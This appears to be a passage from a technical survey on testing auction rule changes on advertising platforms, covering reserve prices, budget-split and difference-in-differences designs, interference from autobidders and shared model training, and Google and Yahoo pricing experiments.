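Platforms can reduce the interference by putting close competitors in the same group. *LACRM* (2026) describes such tests on a large e-commerce advertising platform, with a one-week baseline and a 14-day treatment period. The method infers which advertisers compete, so some interference may remain between competitors it fails to identify.

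### Lazy and eager reserve prices

Whether a platform can test a reserve price on some of its bidders depends on how the auction applies the reserve. *A Field Guide to Personalized Reserve Prices* considers second-price auctions in which each bidder can have its own reserve. With lazy reserves, the auction finds the highest bidder and sells nothing if that bid is below the bidder's reserve. With eager reserves, the auction first removes everyone who bid below their own reserve, then runs among the rest. The winner pays the larger of its reserve and the next-highest remaining bid.

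For example, bidders A, B and C bid 7, 5 and 3. If their reserves are 8, 1 and 2, the lazy auction selects A but sells nothing, because A's bid is below its reserve. The eager auction removes A and sells to B for 3. If the reserves are 2, 6 and 1, A wins in both auctions. A pays the second-highest bid, 5, in the lazy auction, but pays 3 in the eager auction because B is removed.

The two versions give identical results when all bidders have the same reserve. But a test that randomises bidders applies the reserve to only some of them, so the versions differ during the test even if the platform plans to launch a single reserve for everyone.

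In the earlier market, two bidders have values equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A reserve of 1/2 for both raises average second-price revenue from 1/3 to 5/12, a gain of 1/12. If the platform applies the reserve eagerly to only one bidder, average revenue instead falls by 1/24. When that bidder's value is above 1/2 and its rival's is below, it pays 1/2 instead of the rival's lower bid, which raises average revenue by 1/16. When its value is below 1/2, the auction removes it and the rival gets the impression for free, which reduces average revenue by 5/48.

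The paper proves that this pattern holds whenever bidders draw their values independently from the same distribution, under a standard regularity condition. With the best eager reserve, each additional treated bidder except the last lowers revenue or leaves it unchanged. With lazy reserves, treating k of n bidders produces exactly k/n of the full gain, so the platform can calculate the full gain by dividing the change in total revenue by the treated share. The table applies the paper's formulas to five bidders.

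| Bidders with the reserve | Revenue, eager | Revenue, lazy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.666 | 0.668 |
| 2 | 0.664 | 0.669 |
| 3 | 0.661 | 0.670 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| 5 | 0.672 | 0.672 |

The last reserve matters so much because, without it, the one exempt bidder wins for nothing whenever the auction has removed all its rivals.

The researchers also replayed real bids for the five busiest ad slots during part of a day on a large exchange. Lazy revenue rose steadily as more bidders got reserves. Eager revenue rose overall but sometimes dipped, so the problem was milder than in the theory. With the same reserve prices, the revenue gain over no reserve was 13% to 25% larger for eager reserves than for lazy ones. A platform that chose lazy reserves because they are easier to test would therefore give up some revenue. All of these figures come from holding bids fixed, so they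 cover only the inference across assignments.

### One budget for both groups

Query randomisation ensures that each auction uses only one rule, but each advertiser still pays for both groups from the same budget. Suppose an advertiser has $100 and can bid on 100 queries. It buys 100 impressions at $1 each under the old rule, or 50 at $2 each under the new one. The platform earns $100 either way, so the true effect on revenue is zero.

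Now the platform puts 50 queries in each group. Each pair of queries, one from each group, costs the advertiser $3, so the money runs out after about 33 queries in each. The platform has earned about $33 from the control group and about $67 from the treatment group, so the test shows a gain of 100%. If the platform instead reserves $50 for each group, the advertiser spends it on 50 queries in the control group and 25 in the treatment group. The platform earns $50 from each, and the test correctly shows zero gain.

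Basse and colleagues prove that query randomisation gives unbiased results for changes that affect only bids, even when both groups share a quota. This is consistent with the example because their quotas count queries rather than dollars, so a higher price doesn't use up a quota faster. With a dollar budget, a price change also affects how many auctions the advertiser can enter, so the proof no longer applies.

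A joint quota can also hide a real effect. The same paper simulated changes to throttling, the process that decides which queries an advertiser skips to stay within its quota. With joint quotas, the measured effect was about zero whatever the true effect was. Splitting each advertiser's quota between the test groups almost eliminated this bias.

### The budget-split experiment

Liu, Mao and Kang (2020), in *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design*, turned this idea into a general design at LinkedIn:

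1. The platform divides its users at random into two halves.
2. It replaces each advertising campaign with two copies, one for each half, and gives each copy half the budget.
3. It tracks the spending of each copy separately and paces its bids separately.
4. It applies the new rule to one half and keeps the old rule in the other.

Each half is then a complete market with the same advertisers and similar users. The estimate is unbiased if nothing in one half affects the other and a campaign with half the budget and half the audience behaves, on average, like the original. The second condition is less likely to hold for small audiences, because a campaign may need a certain number of users before its bids stabilise. Large ad platforms usually have millions of users, but a campaign aimed at a narrow group might still have too few.

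Liu and colleagues compared this design with tests that randomised users but did not split budgets. Those tests typically produced what the team calls "one to two times overestimation". The team had not seen the bias reverse the sign of an effect, but thought it could if a change helped advertisers that exhaust their budgets and hurt those that don't.

Budget-split experiments can also detect smaller effects than the alternatives. Chen notes that a small business may have a campaign budget under $100 and a large company one over $1 million, so an average over randomly chosen campaigns is very noisy. Liu and colleagues compared designs using an effect that a budget-split experiment would detect 80% of the time. In their two markets, tests that randomised campaigns would detect it 5% and 12% of the time. Switchback experiments, which apply one rule to the whole market for a while and then the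 other, would detect it about 5% of the time, which is how often they would find an effect by chance if there were none. Switchbacks also assume that behaviour under one rule does not carry over into the next period, and bidders that take time to adapt violate that assumption.

To run budget-split experiments, LinkedIn had to change its ad server, spend tracking and pacing software. The design also requires budgets that are easy to divide. Liu and colleagues did not have an exact formula for the estimate's variance, and they left the problem of running several such tests at once to future work. *Statistical Inference and A/B Testing for First-Price Pacing Equilibria* (2023) later developed statistical methods for first-price markets with pacing.

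Dividing a budget could also change how an ad performs. *Valid and Unobtrusive Measurement of Returns to Advertising through Asymmetric Budget Split* (2022) reports tests in LinkedIn's job market that found no significant difference between unequal and equal splits. This result supports using unequal splits, but every ad in the comparison had a split budget, so it provides little evidence about whether splitting a budget changes performance.

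### One return target for both groups

Splitting budgets is not enough if an autobidder is also trying to meet a return target across both groups. The advertiser in the earlier example buys impressions in pairs, at prices of $5 and $14, and each impression is worth $10. A $7 reserve on the cheaper type lowers its spending from $19 to $17.50 per pair.

In a test on half the auctions, a single autobidder can keep buying everything. One pair of impressions from each group costs $19 + $21 = $40, which equals the value of the four impressions. The surplus in the control group pays for the deficit in the treatment group. The test shows this advertiser's spending rising by $2 per pair, when a full launch would lower it by $1.50. The error would last as long as the test, because the autobidder is meeting its target and so would not change its bids.

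Li and Tang found errors of this kind with realistic bidding data from second-price auctions. They applied different boosts (amounts that the platform adds to bids when it ranks them) to a random share of auctions, then computed the true effect by running the whole market under each set of boosts. In one experiment, giving bidders a boost of 5% of their value had almost no true effect on revenue, but the test could show a loss of more than 1%. In another, which halved the platform's actual boosts, the error in welfare (the total value to advertisers) exceeded 1%. Li and Tang say that a difference of 0.5% is enough to change a decision on the platform that supplied the data.

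They suggest comparing revenue with total value in each group, measured in units that set each advertiser's return target to 1. Under either rule, the two should be roughly equal if most advertisers are just meeting their targets. A group where they differ noticeably is probably subsidising the other group or receiving a subsidy from it. The remedy is to give each advertiser a separate autobidder in each group. In the example above, the treatment group's autobidder would then have to meet the target alone, and its spending would fall to $17.50.

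In theory, this gives the correct result if the two groups are alike and the market has only one equilibrium. As the previous section showed, second-price markets with return targets can have several, so two identical halves could settle into different equilibria even under the same rule. Running both halves under the old rule before the test would give some idea of how often this happens.

### When the test randomises advertisers

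Li and Tang's simulations of tests that randomise advertisers produced much less accurate estimates. Each simulated market had 200 bidders and 400,000 auctions, and the bidders adjusted their multipliers after every 1,000 auctions. The tests compared two settings of the bidding software, with 100 bidders using each. To find the true effect, Li and Tang gave all 200 bidders the same setting. The table shows three such comparisons, each averaged over 100 markets. The right-hand columns show the change in the share of revenue from bidders that were on target, meaning their return ended within 2.5% of their target.

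| Comparison | Revenue: true | Revenue: naive | Revenue: corrected | On target: true | On target: naive | On target: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.21% | +13.18% | +0.86% | −3.96% | +2.76% | −1.91% |
| 2 | −0.67% | +3.12% | −0.64% | +2.96% | −0.67% | +0.89% |
| 3 | −0.29% | +13.49% | −0.24% | −3.56% | +5.28% | −4.84% |

In the third comparison, the naive estimate showed large improvements in revenue and accuracy, but the new setting made both worse when everyone used it. The group with the more aggressive software won far more than its share of auctions, which it could not do if every rival were equally aggressive.

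The corrected estimates come from a test that held the number of wins steady. After every 1,000 auctions, the platform calculated the uniform boost, positive or negative, that would have given the treatment group half of the wins, and applied it to the group's bids in the next 1,000. The corrected estimates had the right sign in every case in the table. The correction has so far worked only in synthetic markets, and it assumes that a full launch would leave each group with its normal share of auctions. That assumption is reasonable for a change in bidding software that all advertisers will use, but it would be harder to justify for a rule meant to favour some advertisers over others.

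### Software that learns from both groups

Bidding software trained on records from both test groups learns to bid in a mixture of two markets, but the platform intends to run only one of them.

This bias can be large in the two-bidder market. Switching that market from second price to first price has no long-run effect on revenue, because bidders learn to bid half their values. Suppose the platform applies first price to a random half of the auctions, and bidders can't distinguish the two groups. A bidder that wins with a bid of b pays b in the first-price auctions. In the second-price auctions it pays its rival's bid, which averages b/2. Its average payment is therefore 3b/4, and its best bid is two thirds of its value. When both bidders do this, revenue averages 4/9 in the first-price group and 2/9 in the second-price group.

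The measured gain is 100%, the same as it would have been on the first day. This time the bidders have adapted fully, so running the test for longer would not change the result. The apparent gain is 100% at any treated share, because bidders lower their bids equally in both groups. One warning sign is that revenue in the control group falls from 1/3 to 2/9 although its rule has not changed.

The error disappears if each bid request states the payment rule and the software learns a separate strategy for each rule. A platform can set this up if it runs the bidding software. On an open exchange, however, outside firms decide how to train their software, as trading firms do when a stock market tests a rule on some of its stocks.

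Researchers who study recommendation systems call the general problem symbiosis bias. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) uses theory and simulations to compare three remedies: randomising whole clusters, training each algorithm only on its own group's data, and also dividing the items that the algorithms can recommend. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that isolating the two groups completely is often infeasible, partly because a model with less data makes worse predictions.

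Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026), in *BAFF*, looked for a compromise for firms that bid on behalf of advertisers. When such a firm tests a new model B against its current model A, both usually train on the pooled records. A's records can mislead B in two ways. A may have chosen an ad that B would not have shown, or it may have won an auction that B would have lost with a lower bid. The proposed filter replays each of A's records through B and calculates

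d_ad = (B's rank for the ad that A chose) / K,

d_bid = max(A's bid − B's bid, 0) / A's bid,

where K is the number of candidate ads and B's favourite has rank 0. B trains on the record only if both numbers are below chosen limits. Strict limits keep the records where B would have made nearly the same decision, and loose limits keep everything.

In a simulation with 30 candidate ads, the two models chose different ads in 80% of A's winning auctions. The researchers used KL divergence to measure how far B's choices were from those of a reference model trained only on B's own records, with B serving all the traffic. The divergence was 0.00661 with pooled records and 0.00080 with separate records. It fell to 0.00051 when the pool included only the 22% of A's records where B would have picked the same ad. This filter did better than separate records in all ten repetitions, so a small amount of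 well-chosen shared data helped.

The live results are much less certain. Oh and colleagues ran a test for one advertiser on one supply platform, with five models sharing the traffic for three days. The reference model's cost per click was 19.58 in local currency. It was 9.73 for the model trained on pooled records, 10.74 with separate records and 20.02 with a filter on bids alone. But the 95% interval was 13.33 to 32.16 for the reference and 5.95 to 20.08 for pooled records. The other intervals overlapped with these, so the test can't establish which method is best.

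Training on mixed data can also hide the benefit of a good change. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, define the bias as the effect measured with a treated share ρ minus the effect of a full launch after the system has readjusted. They expect it to be negative in many small tests, because the old algorithm still shapes what users see and what the new one learns from. They describe two cases from the gaming platform Roblox. A new thumbnail format showed no significant effect in tests before each of its two launch phases, but key metrics rose after both. Changes to ranking algorithms showed small gains in tests and consistently larger ones after launch.

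Zheng and Zhao think creators redesigned their thumbnails for the new format and the recommendation system then promoted the content that benefited. This mechanism is plausible, but they report only the direction of the differences, not their size, and other changes around the launch dates could have contributed. The error runs in the opposite direction from the one in the first-price example, so a platform can't correct for shared learning by assuming that tests always overestimate the effect.

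Zheng and Zhao recommend giving each test group its own training data and equal traffic, but warn that this can be very expensive. A cheaper check is to raise the treated share in stages, including one at 50%, and see whether the effect changes. They present this as an approximation, and it would fail in the first-price example, where the apparent gain is the same at every share. The platform would also need to track revenue in the control group as the treated share grows.

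### Adaptation slower than the test

A platform could keep auctions, budgets, autobidders and training data separate between test groups and still miss responses that take longer than the test, especially changes to advertisers' budgets.

In a budget-split experiment, the people who set the budgets see the combined results of both rules. Suppose an advertiser's $100 budget is split equally and buys 50 impressions in the control half and 25 in the treatment half. Its average cost per impression rises from $1 to about $1.33, whereas after a full launch it would rise to $2. An advertiser that would cut its budget at $2 may accept $1.33. If it does cut its budget to $80 during the test, the platform earns $40 from each half. The measured effect is still zero, although the new rule has cost the platform $20.

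## Long experiments that wait for advertisers to respond

The most direct way to capture slow responses is to apply the new rule to all of an advertiser's auctions, leave it in place for weeks or months so that the people who set the advertiser's budget have time to act, and measure how much of the initial gain remains. Platforms rarely publish such tests. The best public evidence comes from internal Google documents that were exhibits in an antitrust case and are summarised in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024).

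### Google's price increases

Google sells text ads on its search pages in a modified second-price auction. Advertisers pay only when someone clicks, and the auction ranks ads by the score

bid × predicted click probability − β,

where β is an allowance for the ad's effect on people's willingness to click in future. The court described three changes that raised prices.

Squashing raises the runner-up's predicted click probability. Suppose advertiser A bids $4 with a click probability of 0.10, B bids $3 with a probability of 0.08, and β is zero. A's score is 0.40 and B's is 0.24, so A wins and pays $2.40 per click, enough to match B's score. If the auction treats B's probability as 0.10, B's score rises to 0.30 and A pays $3.

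Format pricing charges advertisers for the extra text and links that can appear with an ad, and that Google at first provided for free. In 2019 it was replaced by the randomised generalised second-price auction (rGSP), which occasionally swaps the scores of the top two ads so that the runner-up wins. The leading advertiser can guard against a swap by bidding more, so revenue can rise as well as fall when advertisers adapt to this rule.

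Google tested how much of the extra revenue would last once advertisers had responded.

| Test | Change | Share of initial gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma Yellow, 2017 | Format pricing | 50% |
| Kabocha, 2017 | Squashing | about 50% |
| AION, early 2018 | Format pricing | about 50% |
| Potiron, June 2018 | Finer squashing | 50% |
| Before the rGSP launch, 2019 | rGSP | 40–50% expected |

In Gamma Yellow, 15% of advertisers faced much higher format prices for six weeks, and Google found no notable tendency for them to give up formats. AION lasted six months, and the gain in advertisers' spending stabilised at roughly half its initial size. The similar results at six weeks and six months suggest that most of the response came early, but two rounded figures from separate tests are weak evidence about timing.

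The rGSP evidence is harder to interpret. Experiments before the launch indicated that the cost per click of top ads would rise by 5.91% on computers and tablets and 4.85% on phones. If revenue initially rose by as much and 40–50% of that increase lasted, the remaining gain would be about 2% to 3%. But Google's experiments showed a revenue gain of 5.74% two months after launch. Advertisers may not have finished responding by then, or the two sets of figures may cover different ads.

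### The arithmetic of retention

The share of the initial gain that lasts is a retention factor. If a rule change first raises revenue by a proportion g and the factor is s, then

long-run gain = s × g.

With an initial gain of 10% and a factor of 0.5, revenue ends up 5% higher. Google's documents put the short-term potential of another change, Stateful Pricing, at more than $6 billion a year. A factor of 0.5 would reduce that to about $3 billion.

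The retention factor also reflects how advertisers respond to price. Suppose the price of a click rises permanently by 10%, and advertisers at first buy as many clicks as before. If spending settles 5% above its old level, the factor is 0.5, and advertisers are buying 1.05/1.10, or about 95.5%, as many clicks as before. An advertiser with a fixed, binding budget would buy 9% fewer clicks and spend the same amount, so its factor would be zero. A factor of 0.5 could therefore come from a market where half the spending is under fixed budgets and the other half doesn't respond to price, or from one where every advertiser responds moderately. These two markets would react differently to a later change in budgets.

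The five results near 50% all come from price increases in one company's search auction, so they don't establish 50% as a general rule. In the earlier two-bidder examples, the factor is 0 for a switch to first price and 1 for a reserve in a second-price auction. For a reserve in a first-price auction, it is −1/4, because an initial loss of 1/3 becomes a gain of 1/12. The factor is also imprecise when the gains are small. If the initial gain is exactly 5% and the later gain is 2.5% with a margin of error of one percentage point, the factor could be between 30% and 70%.

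### Mostly untreated competitors

In Gamma Yellow, 85% of advertisers did not face the higher prices. After a full launch, each advertiser's competitors would also adapt, so the retention factor could be higher or lower than in the test.

Suppose a surcharge adds 10% to what advertisers pay, and every advertiser that faces it lowers its bids by 5%. After a full launch, the ranking of ads stays the same, but the runner-up's bid, which sets the price, falls by 5%. Revenue settles at 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045 times its old level, so the platform keeps 45% of the initial 10% gain.

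In a test on 15% of advertisers, the runner-up has lowered its bid only about 15% of the time. A treated advertiser therefore pays about 9.2% more per click than before the test, but loses some clicks to untreated rivals that have not lowered their bids. If it loses 2% of its clicks, its spending rises 7% and the test shows a factor of 70%. If it loses 5%, the factor is 37%. The direction of the error depends on how close competing bids are.

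Even six months may not be long enough. A company that plans its advertising once a year may not have reconsidered its budget by then. Higher prices may also discourage new advertisers, who would never appear in the treatment group. Google also planned to adjust prices further once or twice a year, so the market might not have settled after one change before the next began.

### What advertisers know

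The retention factor also depends on whether advertisers know the platform has changed the rules. According to the court, Google's staff worried that advertisers who knew about a test would try to game it and persuade the company to abandon the change. If advertisers didn't know, according to one document, "they will react more naturally". Not telling them is a sensible precaution in an experiment, since an advertiser could cut its spending temporarily to influence the decision.

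But the court also found that Google raised prices in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for ordinary fluctuations. One document described a 10% increase in cost per click as "safe" because prices normally varied that much from week to week. When advertisers notice neither the test nor the launch, the test is a good guide to the launch, but retention could be lower if the platform announced the change.

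A Google executive testified that the main purpose of squashing was to stop a few large advertisers from winning every auction in a category. The court rejected this explanation, partly because 88% of revenue after the change came from searches that had the same ads in the top positions as before. That figure also suggests that squashing raised revenue mainly by making advertisers pay more for the same positions.

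Google may now have to tell advertisers more about changes to its text-ad auction. The *Final Judgment* (2025) of the US District Court for the District of Columbia requires Google to report certain changes to the plaintiffs and a technical committee, and either disclose each one publicly or explain why it need not. The plaintiffs must propose which changes qualify. The requirement exempts experiments but covers changes that result from them. According to PPC Land's *Google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling* (2025), the judge wanted the requirement to focus on launches that Google expects to raise typical advertisers' prices by more than a set percentage, because reporting every change could mean thousands of disclosures a year.

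Google could therefore test a price increase on advertisers who don't know about it, but have to announce the increase when it launches. If the announcement led more advertisers to cut their spending, the retention factor from the test would be too high.

The case is still under appeal. Google wants the appeals court to reverse the finding that it broke the law, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The government wants to keep that finding and also stop Google from sharing search-ad revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Both sides asked for oral arguments as early as December 9, 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

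### Separating learned effects from immediate ones

A long test measures adaptation together with everything else that changes over the same months. If the gain from a higher price halves between September and December, advertisers may have adapted, or the price increase may matter less in the holiday season. Hohnhold and colleagues faced this problem when they studied how Google's users learn to ignore ads or notice them more. They found that changes in the immediate effect could hide the learned effect, and they could not reliably correct for this with a model, so they changed the experiment instead.

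Let y(h, c) be the average outcome for users whose past experience is of rule h and who currently face rule c. With A as the old rule and B as the new one, the result of a long test has two parts:

y(B, B) − y(A, A) = [y(A, B) − y(A, A)] + [y(B, B) − y(A, B)].

The first bracket is the immediate effect of the new rule on users accustomed to the old one. The second is the learned effect. For example, users might click on 10 ads per 100 searches under the old rule, 12 when they first encounter the new rule, and 11 after three months under it. The immediate effect is then +2, the learned effect is −1, and the total is +1.

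One of Google's designs adds a post-period after the test, in which both groups face the old rule, so any remaining difference, y(B, A) − y(A, A), comes from what the treatment group learned. This difference equals the second bracket if the learned habits have the same effect under either rule. However, the result arrives only after the treatment period, which can last several months.

The other design provides results during the test. Google keeps a large pool of users under the old rule and each day applies the new rule to a new random sample of them, for that day only. It compares this sample with users who have been under the new rule all along. Both groups face the same rule on the same day, so the difference between them is the learned effect, y(B, B) − y(A, B).

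In these comparisons, users' willingness to click approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve:

L(t) = L∞ (1 − e^(−θt)),

where L(t) is the learned effect after t days, L∞ is its final value and θ is the speed of learning. Ten different changes to the ad system fitted curves with about the same θ. If users do half their learning in 30 days, a 60-day test captures three quarters of the final effect, and the company can divide the result by 0.75 instead of waiting. These studies helped persuade Google to change its ad ranking in 2011 to account for an ad's long-term effect on users, which is also the purpose of β in the score above.

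The designs are less reliable for advertisers because advertisers bid against each other. If treated advertisers enter the post-period with smaller budgets, they push prices up less, which changes the control group's spending too. Large advertisers are also too few and too different from one another for a platform to draw a new comparable sample every day.

A platform could still adapt both ideas. In a post-period, bidding software would return to its old multipliers within hours or days, so a difference that lasted longer would point to decisions by people, such as budget cuts. The platform could also introduce the new rule to different groups of advertisers on different dates, then compare, on the same day, a group that has had the rule for six months with one that has just started. This would separate adaptation from seasonal changes, although most of each group's competitors would still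 be under the old rule.

### Yahoo's floors

Some rules are meant to change bids. *Optimizing Floors in First Price Auctions* (Alcobendas, Diaz and colleagues, 2023) describes how Yahoo sets floors for its display ads so that bidders shade less. Most bidding firms react to the floor in the bid request. On one ad placement, a higher floor changed the whole distribution of a firm's bids above that floor.

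Yahoo applies random price floors to 1% of its traffic to learn how each firm's bids depend on the floor. It uses seven days of this data to estimate a distribution of bids for each firm, then chooses the floors that maximise expected revenue, including what it would earn by sending unsold impressions to Google's exchange. Contracts with large bidders prevent Yahoo from using the current day's bids, so it recalculates the floors daily. The contracts also prevent it from setting different floors for firms of the same type, so it sets one floor for firms that bid directly and another for other exchanges.

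In the third quarter of 2022, Yahoo compared 5% of its traffic with these floors to 5% with the floors it had previously set by hand. Total revenue was 1.27% higher with the new floors. On its own exchange, Yahoo sold 13.86% fewer impressions at a 16.57% higher average price, so revenue there was 0.41% higher. Revenue from Google's exchange was 64.48% higher. These percentages imply that Google's exchange supplied only about 1.3% of revenue under the old floors but about two thirds of the gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from selling rejected impressions on Google's exchange, and the higher bids on Yahoo's did little more than make up for lost sales.

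The test lasted three months but could not show how advertisers' budgets responded. Yahoo had introduced the floors on its North American display ads in June 2021, so by the time of the comparison, bidders had faced them on most of that traffic for about a year. In the notation above, the test measured something close to y(B, B) − y(B, A). If advertisers had moved money away from Yahoo because of the higher prices, both groups would have lost revenue and the difference between them might not have changed.

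Alcobendas and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot measure long-term effects and that higher prices may change how bidding firms behave on Yahoo. If firms cut their spending on Yahoo's exchange by only about 1.3%, the whole gain would disappear.

### No trend over 22 days

A platform can also check whether an effect changes during a test. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets*, did this on an Android app store with about 40 million monthly users. Their algorithm chose how many ads to show for each search query, based on revenue and app installations over the previous three days. It served 90% of users, while the rest always saw a fixed number of ads, from one to six.

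Over 22 days in December 2023, the algorithm earned 36.8% more revenue than showing one ad per search, and installations were 1.1% lower. To look for a trend, the researchers fitted

Y_L(d) = α Y_C(d) + βd + ε(d),

where Y_L(d) is revenue on day d for users served by the algorithm, Y_C(d) is revenue for users who always saw one ad, both scaled up to the whole market, and ε(d) is random error. Here α is the ratio between the two and β measures any drift. The estimate of β was 487, with a standard error of 885, so there was no clear trend. Installations showed none either. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan warn that 22 days may be too short for advertisers to adjust fully.

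A longer test of the same kind might still miss advertisers' response, because the experiment randomised users, not advertisers. If advertisers cut all their bids by 10%, revenue would fall by about 10% in both groups, so α would stay the same and β would remain near zero.

An earlier experiment on the same platform also shows that a careful estimate can become outdated. Over 66 days, the best fixed policy was to show three ads per search. During the 22-day period a few weeks later, it was to show five.

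### Estimating a year's revenue from a short test

Long experiments are expensive, especially if the new rule turns out to be worse. Yu (2026), in *Causal Inference on Stopped Random Walks in Online Advertising*, proposes a way to estimate the effect of a reserve price on annual revenue from a shorter test. The test is a budget-split experiment that gives reserve price v a share q of the users and budgets, and reserve price w the rest. After k days, the estimated effect is

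Δ̂ = (V/q) r̄_v − (W/(1 − q)) r̄_w,

where V and W are the numbers of opportunities to show an ad in the two groups, and r̄_v and r̄_w are the average revenues per opportunity. The formula scales each group's total revenue up to the whole market and takes the difference.

Counting the opportunities matters because a reserve price can change how long people stay on the site. Suppose half the users face the new reserve for 14 days and generate 9 million opportunities that earn $0.0022 each, while the other half generate 10 million that earn $0.0020 each. The new reserve raises revenue per opportunity by 10%, but total revenue is $19,800 for the first group and $20,000 for the second. Applied to the whole market, the new reserve would lose an estimated $400 every 14 days, or about $10,400 a year.

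The number of opportunities in k days is random, so the usual formula for a confidence interval doesn't apply. Yu treats total revenue as a stopped random walk, in which each opportunity adds a random amount and the process stops after k days. Bids, page views and remaining budgets form a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one. If the chain settles into a stable long-run pattern, expected revenue is approximately the average revenue per opportunity multiplied by the expected number of opportunities. Yu uses this to derive a confidence interval for Δ̂. The error in the estimated daily effect shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, so detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as long.

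The method depends on the strong assumption that each bid is a fixed function of the page, the reserve price and the advertisers' remaining budgets. A bidder may respond to a new reserve at once and bid less as its money runs out, but it can't learn a new rule for shading its bids. Advertisers may add money to their budgets at random, but higher prices can't make them less willing to do so. Yu leaves open the problem of markets that change over time, for example because new advertisers arrive. The paper is theoretical and does not test the method on data.

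Google's results suggest that the assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a rule change raises revenue by 10% at first, but advertisers' responses gradually reduce the gain to 5%, with half of that reduction happening in the first 30 days. The average gain over the first year is about 5.6%. A 14-day test would measure 9.3%, and applying this to the full year would overstate the effect by about two thirds. An eight-week test would have a confidence interval half as wide, but its estimate would still be too high, at 7.8%.

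A simple way to check whether bidding has settled is to calculate the effect separately for each week. In this example, the effect would fall from 9.6% in the first week to 6.5% in the eighth. If the weekly estimates were precise enough, that drop would be a clear sign that bidding had not settled.

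## Difference-in-differences on ad auctions

A publisher that moves all its auctions to a new rule on one day has no control group of its own. If its revenue rises, the rule may be the cause, or advertisers may be spending more that month. In difference-in-differences, publishers that kept the old rule serve as the control group. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call the method arguably the most popular design for estimating effects without a randomised experiment. It also helps within randomised experiments, because it removes pre-existing differences between the groups.

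### The estimator

With two groups and two periods, the estimate is

DiD = (T₁ − T₀) − (C₁ − C₀),

where T₀ and T₁ are the treatment group's average outcome before and after the rule change, and C₀ and C₁ are the control group's.

One example comes from Xandr (formerly AppNexus), the exchange that Goke and colleagues studied. On September 21, 2017, a global company switched 160 of its publishers, all in smaller countries, from second-price to first-price auctions. Its other 38 publishers, in larger countries, kept second-price auctions until February 2018. The table shows the average price per thousand impressions sold in the 30 days before and after the September switch.

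| Publishers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to first price | $0.61 | $0.85 | +$0.24 |
| Kept second price | $1.19 | $1.10 | −$0.09 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | +$0.33 |

The estimated effect is $0.33, or 54% of the treated publishers' earlier price. A plain before-and-after comparison would have given $0.24, or 39%.

The subtraction is valid only if the treated publishers' price would also have fallen by $0.09 without the switch, which is the parallel trends assumption. The two groups can start at different prices, but then the estimate depends on whether the analyst works in dollars or percentages. In a later switch on Xandr, the treated price rose from $3.07 to $3.72 while the control price fell from $1.38 to $1.11. The effect is $0.92 if the treated price would otherwise have fallen by the same number of cents as the control price, and $1.25 if it would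 have fallen by the same percentage.

The method also assumes that the rule change does not affect the control group. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) lists this assumption alongside parallel trends. If bidders reacted to the first-price rule by moving money to the 38 control publishers, prices there would rise and the estimate would be too low.

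Even when both assumptions hold, the estimate equals the long-run effect only if the effect has stopped changing by the "after" period. Difference-in-differences cannot predict any later change, and it did worst in a laboratory comparison of methods for forecasting settled behaviour.

### Yahoo's reserve prices

Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2009), in *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions*, applied difference-in-differences to a randomised experiment on 461,648 search keywords at Yahoo. As in Google's search auction, an advertiser pays roughly the next-ranked advertiser's bid for each click. The lowest-ranked advertiser shown may have to pay the reserve price, which had been 10 cents for every keyword since 2003.

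In auction theory, the reserve r that maximises revenue solves

r = (1 − F(r)) / f(r),

where F(r) is the probability that a bidder's value is below r and f(r) is the density of values at r. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the answer is 1/2, the reserve in the earlier two-bidder examples. It does not depend on the number of bidders.

To use the formula, Yahoo needed to estimate the distribution of bidders' values for each keyword. It assumed a lognormal distribution, computed the equilibrium bids that many candidate distributions would produce, and chose the one that best matched the actual number of bidders, average bid and spread of bids. The resulting reserve prices had a median of 20 cents and were above 72 cents for a tenth of keywords.

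Yahoo did not go all the way to these prices. For most keywords, it randomly chose a factor a of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 and set the reserve at

a × r + (1 − a) × 10 cents.

A keyword with an optimal reserve of 20 cents and a factor of 0.5 therefore got a reserve of 15 cents. Simulations suggested that moving the reserve about halfway to the optimum would capture most of the gain. Yahoo then adjusted the reserve for each ad's quality, so ads with better scores had a lower reserve.

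Yahoo randomly assigned 95% of the keywords to the new reserve prices and left the other 5% at 10 cents. Ostrovsky and Schwarz compared 30 days in May and June 2008 with 30 days in August. They skipped the weeks in between because Yahoo was phasing in the reserves and giving advertisers time to prepare.

Random assignment makes parallel trends plausible, but it doesn't remove noise. The first estimate was a revenue gain of 12.85%, with a standard error of about 7.6 percentage points. Dropping a single control keyword reduced the gain to around 8%. The trouble was that search volumes had changed a great deal, as people stopped searching for Mother's Day and basketball playoffs and started searching for the Beijing Olympics. Ostrovsky and Schwarz therefore held each keyword's volume at its earlier level and calculated

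(revenue per search after − revenue per search before) × searches before.

This gave a gain of 2.71%, with a standard error of about 0.6 points. The effect varied by type of keyword.

| Keywords | Share of revenue | Effect on revenue |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | +2.7% |
| Fewer than 10 searches a day | 19% | −2.2% |
| 10 or more searches a day | 81% | +3.3% |
| Optimal reserve below 20 cents | 7% | −9.2% |
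| Optimal reserve of 20 cents or more | 93% | +3.8% |
| Fewer than 5.5 advertisers on average | 14% | +10.1% |
| 5.5 advertisers or more | 86% | +2.5% |

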